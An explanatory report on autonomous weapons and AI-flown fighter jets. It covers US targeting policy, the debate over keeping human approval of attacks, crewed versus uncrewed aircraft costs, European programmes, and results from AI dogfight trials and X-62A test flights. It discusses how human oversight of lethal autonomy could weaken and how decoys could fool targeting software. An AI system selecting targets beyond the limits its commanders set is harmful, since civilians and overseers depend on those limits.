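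The 2018 American working paper explains how simple software could stay within these rules without making legal judgements, because a person makes them beforehand. If a commander confines a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, everything inside the boundary is part of a military objective, and the attack resembles artillery fire at the same area. A weapon could also look for a signature that civilian objects generally lack, such as the signals of a military radar. In an air battle, the signature might be a type of radar that only enemy fighters carry.

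Armed forces have long used weapons that act on their own within limits set by a commander. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) traces them to the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped American torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on sound. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that a broad definition of autonomous weapons also covers radar-seeking missiles and many loitering munitions. If the law had always required a person at the moment of firing, many accepted weapons would have been illegal for decades.

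However, these precedents mostly involve narrow target types and limited areas, and the ICRC argues that the law requires more human judgement as those limits widen. The American delegation acknowledged part of this difficulty in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks. It distinguished weapons that help an operator hit an intended target from weapons that select targets the operator did not expressly intend to strike. It also listed for further study the question of when a decision-maker may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. An autonomous jet that labels its own contacts raises this question.

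Despite their opposing slogans, the United States and the ICRC would both allow some attacks that nobody approves individually. The United States wants to rely on national reviews and training, whereas the ICRC wants binding international limits. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* supports the American approach, arguing that the limits the UN General Assembly has called for already exist in Pentagon policy.

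Recent evidence about whether officials follow such policies is mixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. The tenets are guidelines rather than rules, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But a commander who sets limits hours ahead has to trust that the software still behaves as it did in testing, and the Pentagon would need monitoring to detect any change.

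### When the situation changes after launch

Limits set in advance depend on what the commander knew at the time. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches drones against tanks sighted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. American policy doesn't settle whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one.

A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be up to ten kilometres away in any direction after 20 minutes, so an aircraft searching for it might have to cover more than 300 square kilometres. That area may contain villages and civilian vehicles that the commander never considered. Fighters flying at 900 kilometres an hour could be 300 kilometres away in the same time, possibly among airliners or over another country.

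US policy partly addresses this problem, because even an attack on an authorised target can count as unintended if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for example through a ceasefire. Directive 3000.09 also requires a weapon to break off or get an operator's input when its allotted time runs out. For a scattered formation, engineers could write a stricter rule that allows attacks only on aircraft the software has tracked continuously since the approval and treats every other contact as new.

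Such rules work for changes that the software can detect, such as a broken track or an expired time limit. No sensor on the jet can detect a ceasefire, so the news has to arrive over the data link. If the enemy is jamming that link, the jet will keep fighting until its time limit expires. A short time limit reduces the danger but makes the aircraft less useful.

Supporters can point out that circumstances may also change during a cruise missile's flight, which can last an hour. But a conventional cruise missile usually flies to a location that a person chose, whereas an autonomous jet searches for its targets, so the outcome depends more on conditions after launch.

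A commander could approve attacks on any enemy fighter in a given area until four in the morning, so that the permission would still apply if the enemy formation scattered. The commander would then have decided less about any particular aircraft and left more of the choice to software. A narrower order would reflect more judgement about its target but become outdated sooner. A broad order could still reflect careful judgement over open sea, if civilian traffic was excluded and nobody else flew the enemy's types of aircraft. The same order would be much harder to justify near an airport or a neutral border.

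### Whether software might obey the law better than people

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and may shoot too early to protect themselves. An uncrewed weapon has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire when it isn't sure of a target. Arkin also hoped machines would avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. He cited the *Vincennes*, where the ship's own system showed the Iranian airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

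In a later essay in *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin (2015) added that software could decide when not to fire, as a cruise missile might if it detected that its target had changed. This would partly address the problem of changes after launch, and could be useful even when a person had aimed the weapon.

Arkin's claims are about what may become possible. In 2013 his laboratory had only a prototype tested in simulation, and he expected machines to outperform people "not soon and not easily". He wanted to restrict such weapons to narrow missions and to wars between states, where civilians are less likely to be present, and to have them work alongside soldiers with a human override. He also supported a moratorium until research had settled the main questions. Air combat fits his conditions better than fighting in a city does, but citing him in support of unsupervised jets today goes beyond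 what he argued.

Software's lack of fear does not necessarily make it cautious. It will hold fire in doubtful cases only if somebody sets a high threshold for firing and accepts that the enemy will sometimes destroy the aircraft as a result. A commander who is short of jets may prefer a lower threshold. The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but he still considers such targeting unethical. Experience of human error led Ramos (2026) to a different view from Arkin's. *We Shot the Wrong People* draws on a firefight that his US Army Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgement.

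### Kendall's remark and the 2026 targeting doctrine

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in an F-16 that AI software flew in a mock dogfight. After about an hour in the air, he said he had seen enough to trust the software, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons. The Associated Press paraphrased that remark in an article that PBS ran as *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*. It quoted him directly as saying of such AI that "it's a security risk not to have it". The flight let him judge how the software manoeuvred against an opponent already identified, but gave him little basis for judging whether it could tell an enemy from a friend or an airliner.

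The Pentagon moved closer to Kendall's position in April 2026, when it revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces choose what to attack. It did not publish the revision, but Bloomberg reviewed it and described it in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would have a human on the loop. The chapter also raises the possibility of "completely autonomous systems", because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law whatever automated tools they use.

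When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is consistent with the doctrine if it described current practice and the new chapter describes a possible future. But if the Pentagon adopted systems that initiate attacks while people only monitor them, a human would no longer always be in the loop for critical decisions, unless the Pentagon stopped counting those attacks as critical decisions.

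## Whether combat aircraft still need pilots on board

Keeping a human in the loop does not require a pilot in a cockpit. The person who approves an attack could sit in a fighter flying nearby, in a larger aircraft further back or in a ground station. The US Air Force has chosen to put that person in a nearby fighter, and is developing a new crewed fighter, the Boeing F-47, partly for that job. Critics think air forces should stop building crewed fighters and spend the money on uncrewed ones.

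### Two views of the pilot's future

In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, Moscioni (2025) recommends that the United States keep crewed military aircraft "through the end of the century". Moscioni, who flew the EA-18G Growler electronic-warfare jet for the US Navy, expects uncrewed aircraft to serve under pilots. He adopts a division of labour from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which the pilot plans the engagement, ranks the targets and chooses the weapons, while the software handles the manoeuvring and detailed tactics.

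Moscioni recalls how earlier forecasts turned out. In 2015 Ray Mabus, then Secretary of the Navy, said the F-35 "should be, and almost certainly will be", the last crewed fighter his department bought. Ten years later the Air Force announced the F-47, another crewed fighter. Mabus was speaking for the Navy and Marine Corps, so an Air Force aircraft is weak evidence against his forecast, which may still come true.

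Brigadier General Doug Wickert commanded the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force flies an F-16 under AI control. According to Warrior Maven, he told reporters that "fully robotified warfare" was not imminent and, in the site's paraphrase, might be centuries away. General Adrian Spain, head of Air Combat Command, made a more limited claim in CBS News' *AI in the military*. Asked about letting the aircraft act with full autonomy, he said, "I don't think America is comfortable with that yet."

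Elon Musk took the opposite view in November 2024, just after President-elect Donald Trump picked him to help cut federal spending. He wrote that "manned fighter jets are obsolete in the age of drones anyway" and would "just get pilots killed" (SpaceWar, *Trump ally Musk calls for US to replace fighter jets with drones*, 2024). He also called crewed fighters an "inefficient way to extend the range" of missiles and bombs (quoted in Sandboxx, *Is Elon Musk right saying that fighter jets have become obsolete?*).

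Companies that build uncrewed jets have a commercial interest in this argument. Shield AI, the maker of Hivemind, is also developing its own uncrewed fighter, the X-BAT. Kratos promotes the low price of its Valkyrie drone. Both companies can sell aircraft or software to work alongside crewed fighters, so neither needs those fighters to disappear, but both would gain if money moved from crewed to uncrewed aircraft.

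Some officers agree with part of Musk's position. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, now the Air Force's chief modernisation officer, told senators in May 2026 that there would come a point where "a robot fighter is better than a manned fighter", as NDTV reported. Niemi was one of the eight pilots who carried out the F-22's first operational tests, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General CHRISTOPHER J. NIEMI*, so he has no obvious reason to belittle pilots. But he gave no date and did not ask the Senate to cancel crewed fighters. Clint Hinote, a retired lieutenant general, told CBS News that the Air Force needs many more aircraft it can accept losing. This supports buying uncrewed jets, but he did not say the Air Force should buy only those.

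Niemi and Spain could both be right, since one was talking about the future and the other about the present. The timing still matters when buying aircraft, because an air force that orders a crewed fighter now will probably fly it for decades.

### What the aircraft cost

Uncrewed jets cost much less than crewed ones, though the published prices are hard to compare. The F-35A, the Air Force's version of the American stealth fighter, costs $92 million in the latest production lots, up from $82.5 million, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 costs jump in latest production lots*. This flyaway cost covers the jet and the equipment it needs for delivery, including the engine. The version for short runways costs $121.4 million, and the version for aircraft carriers costs $110.8 million.

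The Air Force has not released a contract price for its CCA. Niemi gives a target of $20 million each, but Breaking Defense's *After ‘concerning’ losses, Air Force pushes to replace Reaper faster* notes that this covers only the air vehicle, without all its mission equipment. An earlier goal was about a third of an F-35's price. In March 2026 Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the programme was doing "much better than that", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They’re Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*. He declined to give a figure. A goal tied to the F-35's price also becomes easier to meet when the F-35 gets more expensive. A third of the F-35A's price has risen from $27.5 million to nearly $31 million.

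The table shows how many complete aircraft $1 billion would buy at each price.

| Aircraft | Price each | Number for $1 billion | What the price represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A | $92 million | 10 | Flyaway cost in the latest lots |
| CCA, higher figure | $30 million | 33 | Roughly a third of an F-35A |
| CCA, target | $20 million | 50 | Air vehicle without full mission equipment |

Smaller drones are cheaper still. Kratos's Valkyrie now costs $6 million to $8 million (Trevithick, 2026, *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*), so $1 billion would buy at least 125. The Air Force has not published a price for the F-47, but Frank Kendall told Congress in 2022 that each of the fighters then planned would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At an assumed $300 million each, $1 billion would buy three.

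Comparing fleets by number of aircraft overstates the CCA's advantage. An F-35A usually carries four radar-guided missiles in its internal bays. If each CCA carries two, ten F-35As carry 40 missiles and 33 CCAs carry 66. The uncrewed fleet has more than three times as many aircraft but only about 1.7 times as many missiles. The F-35 also has more powerful sensors, which can find targets for other aircraft. Range also affects the comparison, since a jet that cannot reach the battle without refuelling may need the support of an expensive tanker.

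The purchase price is also a small part of what a fighter costs over its life. The estimated cost of buying and sustaining the whole American F-35 fleet over its lifetime is nearly $2 trillion, a figure Moscioni mistakenly gives as the cost of developing the jet. The Pentagon puts research, development and testing at $106.6 billion and total acquisition at $536.2 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. Most of the remainder pays for operating and maintaining the jets. Uncrewed jets could reduce these costs a good deal, because the Air Force need not fly them every week to keep pilots in practice. But they still need mechanics, fuel, spare parts and secure software, and nobody has operated a large fleet of them for long enough to know the cost.

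The Air Force wants crewed jets to lead uncrewed ones, so it is not choosing between the first two rows of the table. With $1 billion it could buy five F-35As and 18 CCAs at $30 million per CCA, which together would carry 56 missiles on the same assumptions. That is fewer than the all-CCA fleet would carry, but the mixed fleet would have five pilots in the air to direct the CCAs.

### Risk to the crew

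When an uncrewed jet is shot down, no crew are killed or captured, and the commander does not need to send a rescue force like the 155 aircraft that went to recover an F-15E crew from Iran. Hinote said the advantage was that "you don't have to bring the human operator home". Commanders could send such aircraft ahead to locate air defences or draw fire, and even on one-way missions.

He expects this to matter most in a war with China, which would fight close to its own bases. Hinote said American pilots would need to destroy 10 to 20 enemy aircraft for each one they lost to stay in the fight, and that in war games at such odds "we lose". His ratios show the need for more aircraft, but not that CCA would win, which would depend on how well they survived and how often their missiles hit.

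Recent losses of the remotely piloted Reaper show that an uncrewed aircraft can still become too expensive to lose in large numbers. The United States has lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of its inventory, in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. Air Force officials say a Reaper can cost up to $50 million depending on its equipment, so the loss may have been as high as $2.25 billion. No crews died, but Niemi called the rate of loss "concerning". The Reaper is slow and was easier to shoot down than a CCA should be. The Air Force wants a replacement for the Reaper at about $10 million each, not including full mission equipment.

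A crewed fighter leading CCA can stay further back while the CCA take the greatest risks. Major Trent McMullen, who has flown alongside the Valkyrie in tests, told CBS News that he would rather send an uncrewed aircraft than a human pilot into a high-risk area. His preference is consistent with either view on whether combat aircraft still need pilots on board, because in his example a person still leads from the air.

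### The limits of the body and the time it takes to train a pilot

Hard turns force blood away from a pilot's brain. A trained pilot in an anti-g suit can usually withstand about nine times the force of gravity (9 g) for a short time. Software has no such limit. The radius of a level turn is *v*² / (*g*√(*n*² − 1)), where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the load in multiples of *g*. At 900 kilometres an hour, a 9 g turn has a radius of about 710 metres and a 12 g turn about 530 metres, so an aircraft turning at 12 g could turn inside one turning at 9 g.

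An uncrewed aircraft would still need stronger wings to turn at 12 g and a powerful engine to keep up its speed through the turn, and both would raise the price of a jet that is supposed to be cheap. Turning ability also matters less beyond visual range, where the missile does the final chasing and can turn much harder than any fighter. Leaving out the ejection seat, canopy and oxygen system may be worth more than the extra turning ability, because it saves weight and space on every flight.

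The time and money needed to train pilots are a stronger argument for uncrewed jets. A new fighter pilot needs about two years of flying training before joining a combat squadron, and more time to become a good leader. RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2019 that training a basic qualified pilot cost from $5.6 million for the F-16 to $10.9 million for the F-22. An air force cannot quickly replace experienced pilots lost in a war, but it can copy its best software onto every new jet. Moscioni reports that crews testing AI on an F-16 could update the software between flights and sometimes during them.

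The copying also spreads mistakes, and an update that changes how a jet fights needs testing before a pilot can rely on it. CCA also add to pilots' training, because the pilots who lead them must learn to direct uncrewed aircraft as well as fly their own. An air force would save the full cost of this training only if it stopped using fighter pilots.

### Control when long links fail

A CCA's link to a nearby fighter is harder to jam than its link to a distant ground station because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. With the same transmitter and antennas, a signal sent from 50 kilometres away arrives 100 times as strong as one sent from 500 kilometres, so a jammer needs correspondingly more power to drown it out. The fighter can also use a narrow beam that an enemy has trouble detecting.

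The controller could be an officer in a large radar aircraft instead of a fighter pilot. Two aircraft at 12,000 metres can be about 900 kilometres apart before the curvature of the Earth blocks a direct link, so the officer could supervise CCA from well behind them. The officer would also have more room and more screens than a fighter pilot, and would not have to fly the aircraft. But the signal would be weaker over a longer distance and easier to jam, and a large aircraft is an attractive target for long-range missiles. A stealthy fighter can go further forward, but this would put its pilot in danger.

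This argument for crewed fighters depends on whether a person must approve each weapon release. As long as the Air Force requires that approval, someone must be able to communicate with the uncrewed jet, which is easier from nearby when the enemy is jamming signals. If the Air Force allowed attacks within limits set before take-off, the jets could fight without a pilot nearby. Governments that want a person to approve every attack therefore have a practical reason to keep some crewed aircraft near the fighting, even if they would otherwise prefer an uncrewed fleet.

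### Surprise and deception

Spain said that adversaries who let AI make life-or-death decisions would do so "at their own peril", because an enemy can fool or overwhelm the AI. Moscioni cites Wickert's warning that AI sometimes does "unexpected things" in test flights. For example, an enemy might send cheap decoys that look like fighters on radar. A CCA following its rules could fire both its missiles at them and have none left when the real fighters arrived. An experienced pilot might notice that the decoys weren't reacting to being attacked.

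People can also misread a situation, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, and a pilot in a fighter may see the same false contacts as the CCA. McMullen pointed out that a pilot cannot absorb all the data in a complex air battle, while software might process it quickly enough to act. Hinote expects armed forces to come under growing pressure to give machines more freedom over lethal decisions. He said the United States was already paying for the experiments needed to build aircraft that could fire on their own.

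Spain's warning is a good argument for keeping a person involved, but not necessarily in the cockpit. Someone in a ground station could spot the decoys if the data reached the station. A pilot on board has the advantage when the link to the ground fails or when what the pilot sees outside contradicts the sensors, though the latter is rare at long range.

Musk's case rests partly on his claim that shooting down fighters, including stealthy ones, is "laughably easy", and he cited the war in Ukraine. If modern air defences could find stealth aircraft that easily, a CCA would be in trouble too, though its loss would cost less. The small drones in the video Musk posted could not do the F-35's job. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs defence research at the Center for a New American Security, said that most drones the Pentagon was buying to increase numbers were "not nearly as capable as crewed aircraft"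 (quoted in Pickrell, Epstein and Jankowicz, 2024, *Elon Musk Says Human-Piloted Fighter Jets like the F-35 Are Obsolete*). Her objection holds for small drones but applies less to later generations of uncrewed fighters.

### Why the United States is buying the F-47 as well

The F-47 is meant to replace the F-22, which Moscioni says lacks the range and payload for long missions in the Pacific. A chart that the Air Force published in May 2025 listed combat radii of 590 nautical miles for the F-22, more than 700 for the two CCA designs and more than 1,000 for the F-47. The CCA could therefore accompany an F-22 or F-35 on most missions, but would need refuelling or a forward base to go as far as an F-47.

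In 2024, the Air Force paused the fighter programme that became the F-47 because of its cost and reviewed whether it still needed such an aircraft. Trump announced in March 2025 that Boeing would build it, and Boeing is now producing test aircraft for a first flight in 2028 (Stassis, 2026, *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight*). The Air Force expects the F-47 to carry the best sensors and the people commanding the formation. The CCAs would add missiles and go where the risk to a pilot is too high. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, says CCAs "generate mass in highly contested environments", according to AVweb's report on the production contracts.

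Buying both also protects the Air Force against being wrong. If mission software proves unreliable in combat, the Air Force still has a long-range fighter. If the software improves as fast as Niemi expects, it can buy more CCA and fewer F-47s. This protection is expensive, because money spent developing a crewed fighter can't be spent on uncrewed ones. The 2027 budget request still favours crewed aircraft. It includes 38 F-35s and 24 F-15EXs, and nearly $1 billion for CCA, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. That sum would buy about 40 CCA at $25 million each, or fewer once spare parts are included.

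The balance may shift soon. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink expects CCA to take over a substantial part of what crewed fighters do today and the service to have far more autonomous systems by 2030 to 2032, according to DonanımHaber's *ABD, 2032’ye kadar 500 otonom savaş uçağı işletecek*. China also appears to be combining crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Moscioni notes that its two newest combat jets seem from photographs to have cockpits, and CBS News reports that China has also displayed an AI drone. Photographs of test aircraft are weak evidence of what China will eventually buy, and its choice of cockpits would be a poor reason for a rival to build them too.

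### Europe after the Franco-German fighter

France and Germany gave up their joint fighter in June 2026. It was the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project that began in 2017 and that Spain joined in 2019. FCAS was projected to cost €100 billion and included a crewed jet, drones and a secure network called the combat cloud. Rinke (2026) reports in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* that the manufacturers, Dassault and Airbus, could not agree on who would control the work, and that the two countries wanted different aircraft. Officials were discussing a compromise that would keep the network and other systems under the FCAS name.

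German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had openly questioned whether a new crewed fighter still made sense for his air force, but both options his government is considering involve a new fighter. Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme, in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter for about 2035, or Airbus could lead a separate European project for the early 2040s. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius wants a decision by the end of March 2027, according to AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026).

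A German defence ministry paper reportedly recommends working with Sweden and Spain instead of Britain (Linnemann, 2026, *Schweden oder Briten*). Britain, Italy and Japan have already divided the work on their fighter, which would disadvantage German companies if Germany joined, but a new project would deliver its aircraft several years later. Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace con* (2026) reports that France has chosen to develop its own fighter and Spain is waiting for Germany. Linnemann's *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (2026) reports that Germany's choice was still open in mid-November and had drawn criticism from Italy.

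Some of Europe's uncrewed jets do not depend on that choice. In 2024 France announced that it would develop an uncrewed combat aircraft to accompany its Rafale fighters. In 2025 Airbus and Kratos announced plans to supply the German air force with combat-capable Valkyries by 2029, and the German company Helsing unveiled an uncrewed jet called the CA-1 Europa. If these projects keep to their schedules, Germany will be flying uncrewed combat jets with its existing Eurofighters several years before any new crewed fighter arrives.

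## How AI has performed against human pilots and in live firings

Whether fighters still need pilots depends partly on how well software performs in combat. The public evidence comes from a simulated contest in 2020, flights of modified fighters since 2022, and a few missile shots by uncrewed jets since late 2025.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range and within sight. Eight teams entered, from a four-person firm to large defence contractors, and each had less than a year to prepare. At the final on 18–20 August 2020, software from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, won the tournament and then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than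 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and ran the event, and its staff describe the fights in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). Heron's software usually won at the merge, when the two jets first pass each other, with very accurate gun attacks from the front. Banger never hit it. He did survive longer in each round, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He had little time to adapt in five fights. He began with standard tactics, then tried to learn the software's methods, and in the fifth fight he got through the early passes with sharp manoeuvres out of the plane of the turn.

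Five wins are also a small sample. Software that won only 55% of its fights would sweep a five-fight match about once in twenty attempts. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's entry, which finished second, also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. Luck is unlikely to explain two programs winning all ten fights between them. Heron's software had more trouble with Lockheed's than with the human pilot, winning the tournament final by 16 kills to 4.

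The simulation gave the software several things that it would not have in a real cockpit.

| | In the simulation | In a real fight |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's position, speed and attitude | Exact figures with no sensor errors | Estimates from radar, infrared sensors and the pilot's eyes, with errors and gaps |
| The gun | Damage whenever the opponent was inside a set zone | Shells that take time to arrive, can miss and run out |
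| Computing power | A rack of computers and servers | Whatever fits in the jet |
| A near miss | No danger to anyone | A possible collision |

The software's greatest advantage was probably its perfect information about both aircraft. A weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast called the software's aim "superhuman" but pointed out that nobody has such information in a real war (Aviation Today, 2020).

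The rules for the gun also suited software, because they rewarded precise pointing and the software could adjust its controls 50 times a second. Pope and colleagues explain that a jet did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and inside a cone with a 2° aperture extending from the attacking jet's nose. The damage fell linearly from 1 per second at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. A jet lost when its health score reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

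Air Force training rules also handicapped Banger. They forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angles from which they may fire the gun. The software did not have to follow these rules, and it exploited habits they had given him. A pilot at war could ignore the rules too, but he would risk his life in a head-on gun attack. An air force might accept the risk of losing an uncrewed jet that way.

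Some conditions were fair, or even helped the human. The software had to keep within the F-16's own limits, so it couldn't win by turning harder than the real aircraft can. Banger wore a virtual reality headset, and the laboratory had designed its displays to match the information the software received, although he had to read them while flying. He also sat in a room at normal gravity, so he did not have to strain against the forces of a hard turn.

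Colonel Dan Javorsek, DARPA's manager for the programme, said the AI had beaten a human "in this limited environment". He estimated that even a perfect system would take about ten years to reach a combat fighter such as the F-15 or F-16. Getting software into a test aircraft took much less time.

### The X-62A flights

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 modified to carry experimental flight software. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base. In December 2022, 28 months after the AlphaDogfight final, it began flying under AI control for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. It had made 21 test flights for the programme by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

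In that last month the software fought a crewed F-16 in the air for the first time, in trials that Breaking Defense says lasted a couple of weeks. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they could have collided in just over a second.

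Two pilots sat in the X-62A, where they monitored its systems, switched between AI programs and could disconnect the software at any time. They never had to disconnect it during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the software could fly a fighter close to another aircraft without endangering it, which was the main purpose of the tests, but it is not evidence of which aircraft would have won.

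The flights were fairer to the human pilot than AlphaDogfight in one respect, because the team wrote training rules into the software, according to Johns Hopkins APL. The weapons were still simulated. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot who specialises in remotely piloted aircraft, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the software received all the data it needed about its adversary, perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, and did not have to find the other jet with sensors. Real sensors could produce megabits of data every second, and software would have to use that data to work out where the enemy was.

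Search adds that the X-62A had not integrated real-world sensors or faced either jamming or an uncooperative adversary. The September 2023 fights therefore tested whether software could outmanoeuvre an opponent that transmitted its position to the jet, which an enemy pilot would not do.

### Who won the dogfights

The Air Force and DARPA have not published the results of the AI's dogfights against a crewed F-16. When they announced the dogfights in April 2024, officials said the AI had performed well but refused to say how often it won, according to Defense News (2024). They cited "national security reasons" (Defense One, 2024). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed the programme for DARPA, acknowledged that gaps remained between simulated and real tests.

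About two weeks later, the Associated Press went further, stating in a report on Frank Kendall's X-62A flight, carried by PBS, that some versions of the AI "are already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". The agency had a reporter at Edwards and access to the test pilots, so the claim deserves some weight. But the report gives no source for it, and omits the number of fights, the starting positions and any information about the losing pilots. It also doesn't make clear whether the wins came in the air or in a simulator, where the same teams also train and test their software. The claim could describe a program that won three of five fights from an advantageous position or one that won all fifty from a neutral start.

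The report is also hard to reconcile with the official number of flights. It refers to about two dozen similar flights *since* the first dogfight in September 2023, whereas the official total of 21 covers the ten months *up to* that September. Both could be right, since DARPA confirms that combat manoeuvres continued in 2024, or the reporter may have misunderstood the earlier total.

Even an official win rate would be difficult to interpret. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights and tried programs from several developers, so the early results would come from different software than the later ones. An observer would need to know which version fought, how many times, from what starting positions and against how many different pilots.

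During Kendall's own flight on 2 May 2024, the X-62A flew at more than 550 miles an hour, subjected him to 5 g and came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. The news report gives no winner for that fight either.

### Evading missiles and keeping within limits

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin later used the same aircraft to test software they had trained to evade missiles, in a joint project called Have Remy. According to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, engineers tried many versions in randomly varied simulations and took only the best to Edwards. Human pilots took the X-62A into the air, handed control to the AI through a tablet and stood by to take over while it manoeuvred to evade simulated missiles.

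SlashGear gives no success rate. The simulated missiles could behave only as their programmers expected real ones to, and enemies keep the performance of their best missiles secret. Have Remy is therefore better evidence that the software can fly violent evasive manoeuvres in a real jet than that those manoeuvres would save the jet from a real missile.

The X-62A has also been used to test software that keeps the aircraft within fixed safety limits, whoever is flying. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on flights in September 2024 in which human pilots at times deliberately tried to push the jet past those limits. The system passed all 14 tests. Its developers had to specify the limits, but they didn't need to predict what a pilot might try. The same approach could restrain an AI whose manoeuvres are hard to predict, but the flights in the paper had a human at the controls.

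### Combat beyond visual range

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) says that fighting beyond visual range first became common in the Vietnam War and has gradually become the main form of air combat as weapons and sensors have improved. The AlphaDogfight and X-62A dogfights therefore tested a kind of fight that pilots now expect less often. For the CCA jets, long-range performance matters more than dogfighting.

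DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), deals with combat involving several aircraft on a side. The AlphaDogfight matches were one against one, although the teams later simulated two-against-one fights. AIR will develop its software on crewed F-16s and then transfer it to an uncrewed combat aircraft, according to a DARPA caption by Wertz (2026) in *AIR*.

The F-16s come from a related programme called VENOM, which adds an autonomy kit to fighters from the regular fleet. In July 2026 an AI program flew one of them for the first time, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Smith (2026) explains in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that the pilot in the cockpit can use a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing, while Smith calls it "human-in-the-loop". Both terms refer here to who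 controls the aircraft, not who approves a weapon.

The AIR programme was at an early stage in the autumn. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, told Shephard that tests would move from single aircraft towards groups (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

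Long-range combat is harder for software partly because the opponent is out of sight and may be trying to stay undetected. Small sensor errors also grow with distance. If a sensor misjudges an aircraft's direction by 1°, the estimated position is about 9 metres out at a range of 500 metres, but more than a kilometre out at 60 kilometres. Search lists other problems that a combat jet's software would have to handle:

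- Radar warning receivers, which detect enemy radar, can report threats that are not there.
- Some radar signals leave the target's distance or speed ambiguous.
- Infrared cameras can lose an aircraft that doesn't stand out against the sky.
- Without satellite navigation, a jet's estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles (1.5 kilometres) an hour or more.

With missiles, the results of a decision also take much longer to appear than in AlphaDogfight, where the software scored as soon as its nose pointed at the opponent. A missile that averages one kilometre a second needs a minute to travel 60 kilometres. During that minute the target may turn away and leave the missile without enough speed to catch it, while the attacker may have to keep flying towards danger to update the missile's guidance. At the AlphaDogfight rate of 50 control decisions a second, the software would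 make 3,000 decisions between launch and result. Working out which decisions caused a hit or a miss is difficult for both the software and its developers.

Finally, the enemy can deceive the sensors with jamming and decoys. Opponents could not do this in AlphaDogfight, because the simulator gave the software their true positions.

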